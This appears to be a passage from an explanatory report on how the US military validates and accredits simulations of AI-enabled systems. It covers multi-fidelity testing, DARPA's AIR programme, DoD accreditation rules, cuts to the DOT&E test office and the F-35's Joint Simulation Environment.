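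A high correlation can also be misleading. In both models, munitions take longer to reach a distant vehicle, and this alone could produce a correlation of 0.9 even if the models give completely different results when the munitions disagree. The method is also of little use for rare failures. If the low-fidelity model never produces a stall, its stall rate is zero in every situation, so there is no correlation to use and the estimate is no more precise than one from 50 high-fidelity runs alone.

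### Measuring the gap between levels

Tests of an AI system also differ in fidelity, and different organisations often run them. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA), discusses how to combine the results. Its example is software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. For people, the tests used the original video and two blurred versions. For vehicles, they used footage from a basic drone and from one with a better camera. The paper also compares the software's performance on video-game scenes and on combat footage.

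They recommend five actions:

- Developers should share summaries of their test data.
- Everyone should document the fidelity of each model and the test conditions.
- Analysts should establish how the models and tests relate to one another.
- Testers should combine results from tests with full, partial and no access to the system's internal workings.
- Researchers should develop methods for integrating all this evidence.

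A summary can be useful even when the maker keeps the raw data secret. In the paper's example, a map of errors showed that most missed or wrong detections lay near the edge of the picture, so a tester would know to place vehicles there. But the paper is a proposal illustrated with one drone's vision software. It does not measure how well results at one fidelity predict results at another, and its example does not include interacting systems.

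One way to measure the gap is a formula in the Department of Defense guidebook on simulation for testing. For each combination of inputs, it compares a model's average *m*₁ and standard deviation *s*₁ with a referent's average *m*₂ and standard deviation *s*₂:

fidelity = exp[−(*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / 2*s*₂²] × exp[−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)² / *s*₁*s*₂].

The score is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the averages or standard deviations move apart. The full version also adjusts the standard deviations for measurement resolution. Suppose the high-fidelity simulation is the referent for a low-fidelity model that ignores message delay. The low-fidelity model always averages 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 5. With no delay, the high-fidelity simulation averages 21 seconds with the same standard deviation, and the score is 0.98. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it averages 35 seconds with a standard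 deviation of 10, and the score falls to 0.20. Analysts can then restrict the low-fidelity model to short delays or correct it.

### DARPA's fast models of air combat

DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reported the launch of DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which develops AI pilots for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. According to the programme's page, DARPA's *AIR*, one of its two technical areas is developing fast, accurate models that capture uncertainty and improve automatically with more data.

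Morris reported in *DARPA, Lockheed Team Up for AI-Enabled Weapons Drones* that Lockheed Martin won a $4.6 million contract to build surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons within 18 months. BAE Systems won about $4 million for similar work, according to Design & Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program*. A surrogate can be much faster than the simulation it approximates, but one fitted to a simulation that omits message delays will omit them too.

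In February 2026, Li and Castor published *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, a paper from work supporting AIR. They trained four kinds of machine-learning model to predict which of two teams of two AI pilots would win a simulated fight. The models used 53 features, such as distance, altitude, speed and remaining missiles. One predicted the winner with 87.8 per cent accuracy after a minute of the fight, and the best overall reached 91.7 per cent.

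Analysts could use such a predictor to stop simulated fights early and save computing time. But the 8.3 per cent of fights it gets wrong may be the most useful for finding emergent behaviour, because something unusual may have happened in them. Stopping a fight after a minute would also hide any interaction that begins later. The fights were simulated, so the accuracy figures measure only how well one model predicts another.

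*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the programme began simulation in 2024, followed by months of ground tests, and that pilots first flew the modified aircraft in June 2026. About a month later, an AI agent controlled one in flight with a pilot on board. Aerospace America quoted Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, as saying that AI pilots in earlier tests on the X-62A had "perfect" information and engaged with simulations instead of live sensors. The new flights use the same sensors and communications as ordinary F-16s. This matters for validation because a flight with perfect information cannot show how sensor errors affect an AI pilot's behaviour.

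The plan is to progress from one-against-one fights to two against two and then four against four. DARPA (2026) listed multi-aircraft flights and better, faster model development as remaining work, and gave no accuracy figures for the models. The public results therefore do not yet show whether AIR's fast models can predict how a group of real aircraft will behave. The first two-against-two flights would be a good test if analysts recorded the models' predictions beforehand.

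### When the cheap model omits the cause

The main objection to searching for failures with a low-fidelity model is that it cannot reproduce a failure whose cause it omits. Suppose the real munitions stall when messages arrive 1.5 seconds late, but the low-fidelity model delivers every message instantly. The stall will never appear, however many runs there are. An adaptive search will not help, because it uses only the model's own results, and 600,000 runs without a stall may wrongly convince analysts that the munitions do not stall.

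The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to gather more live data on inputs that strongly affect a simulation's results and less on those that do not. This is sensible if the simulation includes the right causes. But a model that ignores message delay, for example, cannot show its effect, so testers who followed the advice would collect little data on it, even if it were the input they most needed to study.

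Detailed simulations can have the same fault. Bergin and colleagues built their virtual test track in a commercial game engine, and warn that virtual lidar in such engines usually works better in bad weather than real lidar. A search on that track could wrongly suggest that rain and fog were harmless to a convoy. They turned to an Army simulator that calculates how much energy each laser beam would lose to absorption or scattering by rain, snow or dust. Its developers check each sensor model against the manufacturer's specifications, laboratory tests and field measurements in different weather, and may have to readjust the model when the manufacturer updates the sensor's software.

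Sometimes a low-fidelity model's results still show analysts where to look for failures. In the spacing example without delay, matching vehicles with *k* just below 1 settle but swing longest, and these are among the pairs that fail once measurements are delayed. Analysts who repeated the longest-swinging pairs in a simulation with delay would quickly discover the problem. There is no such clue in the stalling munitions example if the low-fidelity model handles those situations easily.

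Repeating randomly chosen "safe" situations in the detailed simulation reduces the risk. As with live trials, 59 repeats would probably reveal at least one failure if the failure rate were 5 per cent, but would more likely than not reveal none if it were 1 per cent.

Analysts can also search the detailed simulation directly by creating faults in it. The Army truck laboratory could drop, duplicate or delay messages between vehicles and corrupt a chosen percentage of the lidar readings. When it blocked every message, the following truck briefly stopped completely. An analyst who saw this would know to include message loss in a low-fidelity model of the convoy, because the vehicles behind have to react to the stop. A covering array can keep the number of such runs small.

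For a third check, the analyst writes down everything the low-fidelity model leaves out, in line with Seif and colleagues' advice to document fidelity. The analyst then adds a crude version of each item and varies it widely. The message delay, for example, could be a single number between 0 and 5 seconds. The analyst can find that the pair stalls at some delays and not at others without knowing the true delay, and engineers then know which delay to measure.

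Analysts should compare the order of events as well as the outcomes. For example, the munitions might abort in both simulations, but in the low-fidelity one because they disagree with each other, and in the high-fidelity one because their batteries are low. The outcomes then match only by coincidence, and they would differ if the batteries were fresh.

These checks can reveal a cause that is in the detailed simulation or on someone's list of possible causes. If a radio fault is in neither, only tests on the real equipment can reveal it.

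### Agreement between simulations

Two simulations can agree because they share the same assumptions. *Networked Cooperative Autonomous Munitions Digital Twin Modeling Utilizing Model Based Systems Engineering* (Reed, 2022) models a swarm of cooperating munitions twice, once as a set of logic diagrams and once in the physics-based simulator AFSIM. The swarm searches an area and uses several views to confirm a target, and a lead munition holds an auction to recruit others. To keep the two models consistent, Reed designed the logic model to parallel the AFSIM one and automated the transfer of design values from the diagrams to AFSIM.

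Comparing the two models helps with verification because a difference between them may expose a coding error or an ambiguity in the design. But the munitions were only a concept and Reed used notional data, so agreement between the models could not show how a real swarm would behave. If the design wrongly assumed that every bid in the auction arrived, both models could contain the same mistake.

The Department of Defense guidebook builds this limit into a scoring scheme for validation. It ranks referents from 1 to 9, with expert judgement at 1, predictions from physics at 2, data from simulations with real software or hardware in the loop at 6, live tests of the system at 8, and data from real operations at 9. A model's overall score cannot exceed the level of its best referent. A low-fidelity model that perfectly matches the makers' software in simulation can therefore score no higher than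 6.

Two simulations can agree and both be wrong, as the example of the vehicles that keep their distance shows. Suppose a maker's specification gives *k* as 0.9 when it is really 1.2. A moving-point model and a detailed simulation that both use the specification will predict that a pair settles, and their correlation could be 1. By the formula for paired runs, 50 runs of the detailed simulation would then be as informative as 10,000, yet the real vehicles would collide on the third step. If the detailed simulation ran the vehicle's actual software instead, their results would differ, so at least one would have to be wrong, and a live test of the pair could show which.

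## Accreditation: from evidence to an official decision

Tests of a real pair of AI systems may show that a simulation is right about some things and wrong about others. An official then has to decide whether to accredit it. In the US armed forces, each accreditation covers one intended use of one version of the simulation.

### Who does what

A developer builds the simulation, a validation agent compares it with the real world, a user needs an answer from it, and an accrediting authority decides whether the user may rely on it. Since September 2024, the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61 has required this process for every simulation that supports a decision in the department. The department's Manual 5000.102, issued that December, sets stricter rules for simulations used in place of live data in operational tests.

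Under the manual, a simulation's manager is responsible for developing, verifying and validating it. *Joint Simulation Environment (JSE)* (2022), a set of slides from the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), argues against letting developers validate their own product, even when they work for the government. Under the manual, the operational test agency provides the independent check by writing the accreditation plan and deciding whether to accredit the simulation.

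Instruction 5000.61 also specifies who makes the final decision on whether widely shared simulations represent each force accurately. The Army decides for its own forces, the Navy for its own, and the Defense Intelligence Agency for foreign forces. If an Army drone and a Navy drone meet an enemy drone in such a simulation, each organisation makes the final decision about one drone, but the instruction doesn't give any of them the final decision about how the three interact.

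The manual partly fills this gap. When a programme's system is meant to work with others, a working group under the programme manager must validate how the models connect and exchange messages. The manager must also make agreements with the owners of outside models and plan how to control their versions. This works only if the connection between the systems was planned. In the opening scenario, nobody intended to pair the two munitions, so probably no manager would have been responsible for simulating them together.

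### The documents in order

The templates come from Military Standard 3022, the Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulation*. The standard dates from January 2008, and Instruction 5000.61 cites the April 2012 version. The four core documents are an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, a report on the results, and an accreditation report. The instruction calls for using the templates as far as practicable, but the manual requires validation plans to follow the standard's outline.

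The user starts by stating the intended use. Suppose an army wants to send two vehicles from different makers down a road in line, and wants to know whether they will settle at a 20-metre gap. Vehicle A corrects by 1.2 times the error it measures, and vehicle B corrects by 0.7 times. "Studying convoys" would be too vague a use, because nobody could say how accurate the simulation had to be.

The accreditation plan then sets the acceptability criteria, the standards that the simulation must meet. In the earlier spacing calculation, the simulated pair multiplies its error by −0.9 at each step, and a real pair diverges if its multiplier goes beyond −1. If the simulated multiplier is off by more than 0.1, the real pair could therefore diverge even though the simulated pair does not. To leave a margin, the test agency might allow the multiplier to be off by 0.05, which means predicting the gap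 to within half a metre one step after a 10-metre error. The manual calls for setting these criteria at the beginning of the process, before the results can influence them.

The validation plan explains how the team will check the criteria. It lists the results to compare, the conditions to vary and the live data to collect, and justifies the number of trials. It must also list conditions that the team will not vary but that could significantly change the results. For the vehicles, this list should include delay in measuring the gap. The manual forbids validating a simulation with data that its makers used to create, fit or train it.

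The validation report gives the results, with estimates of random and systematic error. For conditions without live data, the manual lets the team use sensitivity analysis, a more detailed simulation, expert review, or separate tests of each part and its connections. It warns that the lack of live data may still prevent accreditation for those conditions.

Finally, the accreditation report records the decision. For programmes on the oversight list of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, it must come before those simulation runs that count towards the official test, unless DOT&E grants a waiver. The authority can approve less than the user asked for.

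NATO countries have a comparable guide, the *Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation* (2012), published by the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization. Validators following it break the user's need into acceptability criteria, then build an argument from the evidence to the claim that the simulation is acceptable. They finish with a recommendation, which the user may reject. Unlike Instruction 5000.61, the guide is not binding, but the written argument would be useful for AI systems because validators could trace which claims depended on the old version after a software update.

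### A draft statement for the two vehicles

An accreditation statement can be short. The test results and version numbers in this one are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Two-vehicle spacing model, version 3 |
| Permitted use | Predicting whether one vehicle A (software 4.1) and one vehicle B (software 2.6) will settle to a 20-metre gap on a dry, level road, from a starting error of up to 10 metres |
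| Excluded uses | Two vehicles of the same type; three or more vehicles; delayed or jammed measurements; estimates of how often vehicles will collide in service |
| Evidence | Trials of each vehicle with a passive partner, used to set the model; 20 later runs of the real pair, used only to test predictions filed beforehand |
| Error limits | The model's multiplier is −0.90. The live runs gave −0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.93 to −0.89. The error is therefore probably no more than 0.03, against a permitted 0.05 |
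| Expiry | Immediately, if the software, gap sensor or spacing settings of either vehicle change; otherwise after one year |
| Decision | Accredited by the operational test agency for the permitted use only |

The exclusions prevent some serious mistakes. For example, this pair would diverge if the gap were measured with a one-step delay, but the model has no delay and would still predict that the pair settles.

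The model would correctly predict that two A vehicles diverge, but the statement excludes that use because nobody has tested the model against such a pair. To lift the exclusion, an army would need some live runs of two A vehicles, with safeguards.

### When the software changes

Instruction 5000.61 ties each accreditation to a version of the simulation and requires validation to continue throughout the simulation's life, but it sets no expiry date for the accreditation. The main rule for the real systems is the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires programme managers to set criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests, and testers to specify the retesting that a retrained model needs.

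An expiry clause is stricter, and small updates show why it may be necessary. Suppose vehicle A's maker raises its correction factor from 1.2 to 1.35, which it could honestly describe as a minor change. With a passive partner, a 10-metre error becomes −3.5 metres after one step instead of −2, and the vehicle still settles. But with vehicle B, the multiplier goes from −0.9 to −1.05, so the pair diverges.

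But immediate expiry would create a lot of work for a larger force. If ten types of drone each had four updates a year, each of the 40 updates would affect the nine pairs that include the updated drone, and 360 accreditations would lapse a year, or about one a day. For programmes on DOT&E's oversight list, the manual on simulations also requires the validation plan to reach the office at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the official runs. If a maker updated its software every month, an accreditation could be out of date almost as soon as the agency signed it.

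One way around this is to approve a retesting procedure in advance. After an update to vehicle A, testers would first measure its correction factor with a passive partner. If the factor had changed by less than 0.02, five live runs with vehicle B might be enough to renew the accreditation. A larger change would require repeating all 20 runs. The validation plan would stay the same between updates, so DOT&E could review it once.

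Neural networks have no single factor to measure, so testers would have to replay logged situations through the new software, as they do when weighting old data. Much of this can run automatically, and Manual 5000.101 tells testers to automate as much as possible. If the new software makes different decisions in encounters with another maker's system, it should not be exempt from joint tests just because few of its decisions changed overall.

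### What the AI rules say about emergent behaviour

Manual 5000.101 requires testers to characterise and document emergent behaviour, which it defines as unexpected behaviour arising from the interactions of simple components "within a complex AI system". This definition covers unexpected behaviour that arises between a drone's camera software and its route planner. It covers behaviour that arises between two drones from rival makers only if somebody treats the drones as one system. A programme could therefore comply with the manual without testing its drone alongside others.

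The manual also leaves out reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced methods until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. Generative AI includes the language models that might plan missions. The main rule for testing AI therefore doesn't cover some of the systems most likely to surprise their testers, although a simulation of them would still need accreditation under Instruction 5000.61.

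Under Manual 5000.101, the ordinary accreditation rules apply when simulation supplements live tests of an AI system. The manual also recommends connecting live systems with virtual and constructive simulation to explore failures safely, and it requires testers to keep some test data hidden from developers. For a group of systems, it would make sense to hide some combinations of partner systems too.

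Two guidebooks cover the earlier tests, done during development. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) lists emergent behaviour among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. It warns that the complexity of AI models and their sensitivity to small changes in input make it hard to generalise from particular tests. It has a section on simulation for machine learning, but leaves a fuller treatment of accrediting data and models to later editions.

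The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It recommends extensive simulation, mixed live, virtual and constructive tests, and automated searches for unusual results. It also covers systems that interact and team with other systems, and discusses interoperability as a separate challenge, but has no chapter on emergent behaviour. The guidebook describes itself as "not a directive", so programmes are not required to follow its advice.

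### A smaller test office

For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the overall plan for using simulations, reviews the validation plans and analyses the results independently, but it does not accredit the simulations. Its reviewers belong to neither the programme nor the armed service that wants the weapon.

On 27 May 2025, the Defense Secretary ordered large cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified them by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work, which affected how quickly the forces could get the best systems. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the staff would fall from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

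A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cited the audit and called the cuts "costly and reckless".

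The office remains, and its current director, Amy Henninger, took the post in March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Under the manual, the operational test agencies still make the accreditation decisions, but people outside the armed services can no longer check them as closely. That matters most for new kinds of simulation, because a reviewer who has never seen a simulation of AI systems from several makers will need more time to find its weaknesses, and probably help from someone who understands the software.

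### The F-35's simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment puts real pilots in simulated F-35 cockpits to fight simulated enemies. The F-35's formal operational testing began in December 2018, but the simulator was not ready for use in it until 2023. Testers then used the simulator to complete the remaining mission trials. DOT&E signed its test report in early 2024 and concluded that the simulator had "enabled adequate testing". The report informed the decision to start full-rate production in the $2 trillion programme.

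NAVAIR's slides show how the validators worked from the intended use down to the data they needed. For a mission to stop enemy strike aircraft, the measure of success was the proportion stopped before they could release their weapons. The validators then asked how much this proportion depended on the accuracy of the F-35's picture of its targets, and how much that picture depended on the radar's accuracy. They could then judge the importance of a radar error by its effect on the mission.

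For each component, the validators drew up a grid of measures and conditions, such as detection range at high and low altitude. Analysts searched existing records for real data to fill it. The validators kept the categories vague so that more old data would fit. This made gaps easy to spot, but it could also put quite different conditions in the same box.

The validators then used a statistical test to check whether the real and simulated data, mainly for components, could have come from the same distribution. A component passed if there was enough data and the test found no significant difference. If it failed, they assessed what the difference might mean tactically.

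Passing such a test can mean very little when there are few live results. The slides do not name the test, but a common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With ten real and ten simulated results, the gap must reach 70 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With ten real results and unlimited simulated ones, it must reach about 41. A simulated radar that detected 90 per cent of its targets beyond 50 km could therefore pass even if the real one detected only half of its targets beyond that range. The minimum amount of data is crucial for this reason, and an equivalence test, like Toubman's for the pilots' ratings, would be stricter if the validators set a sensible margin.

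The slides also list problems that can slow this work. Few people understand both validation and the system being validated, and several projects compete for them. Data may be hard to find or unsuitable, contracts may not require what the validators need, and the time for validation tends to shrink when programmes run late.

The simulator has several gaps as a precedent for groups of AI systems. It tested one type of aircraft, with real pilots deciding how to respond to one another. Replacing the pilots with software from several makers would require evidence about that software's decisions. The simulator's models of enemy weapons came from intelligence agencies, so their referent was presumably often an estimate rather than a measurement. Its statistical tests were mainly for components, not for systems operating together.

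### The Joint Training Confederation

In the 1990s, US forces linked simulations that the armed services had built separately. The Joint Training Confederation began with an Army simulation of ground war and an Air Force simulation of air war, and later added others for the Navy and Marine Corps. Commanders and their staffs used it to practise running large joint operations.

Each simulation controlled its own units and sent the others information about them. When a simulated Air Force jet bombed an Army unit, the Air Force simulation reported the attack and the Army simulation worked out the damage. Together, the two programs could produce the wrong losses even if neither had a coding error. For example, the Air Force program might treat a bomb as aimed at one tank while the Army program spread its effects over a whole battalion.

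This is the closer precedent for joining models from different makers, and it shows why the manual now requires validation of the connections as well as the models. But people made the main decisions, and the simulated units were mostly whole formations rather than individual vehicles running their own software. The purpose also required less accuracy, since a staff can practise coordinating air support even if the simulated losses are somewhat wrong.

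### Is accreditation just slow paperwork?

People who run military simulations often work to tight schedules, and a force that waits for perfect evidence may have to fight with older weapons. CNAS (2025) makes the related argument that the Pentagon should adapt its safety rules to AI-enabled systems because their risk to human lives differs from that of crewed systems.

An Army laboratory has proposed accrediting more. Yanoschik and Willis (2021), in *A Framework for the Accreditation of Simulation-Based Experiments*, described how visitors to the Maneuver Battle Lab kept asking who accredited its experiments. Army rules required accreditation of the simulation but not of the whole experiment. They proposed that a qualified person should approve each of four parts:

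- the simulation and its data;
- the scenario, including the terrain and how the enemy fights;
- the rooms, networks and computers;
- the plan for analysing the results.

The experiment should not be accredited if any part of it falls short. A good simulation can still give useless results if the scenario is a static defence and the question is how to command on the move. The room layout also matters, because a company commander who can see a platoon leader's screen knows more than a real commander would. The same approach would help with groups of AI systems. For example, an experiment on two munitions should fail accreditation if the scenario never interrupts their messages, or if the analysts record only hits and miss any stalls.

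The proposal is weaker on evidence and independence. It calls face validation the soundest technique for military experiments and ranks it above empirical validation. Relying on expert judgment may be unavoidable for weapons that do not exist yet, but experts are poor at judging how often AI systems from different makers will fail together. The lab also adjusts its models until an experiment starts, so the version it runs may differ from the one the experts approved.

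The head of the lab's own simulation branch is the accrediting official, and the leader of the team that runs the simulation also validates it. Outside experts review the work, but the sponsor also comments on the report before the lab's director signs it. Yanoschik and Willis note that no customer has ever disputed a finding. This reflects well on the lab's service, but a customer could easily accept a wrong finding that nobody had compared with a real trial. The U.S. Army has since revised its accreditation policy in *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025).

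Instruction 5000.61 already allows for the complaint about paperwork, since it directs users to balance the effort against the importance and risk of the decision. A rough calculation can show how much effort is justified. Suppose a simulation has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether two types of drone collide, and validation would catch 80% of such mistakes. If acting on the mistake would cost $50 million in lost drones and redesign, validation is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $50 million, or $4 million, less the cost of any delay. If the simulation only helps testers choose which formation to fly next, and a mistake would waste $200,000 of range time, validation is worth $16,000.

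For the second use, a one-page statement and a few checks would be enough. The first use justifies live joint runs and an accrediting official from outside the team that built the simulation. If the decision cannot wait for that evidence, the commander can consult the simulation anyway, but the report should label it unaccredited. The force should then keep the two types of drone apart until they have been tested in flight together.
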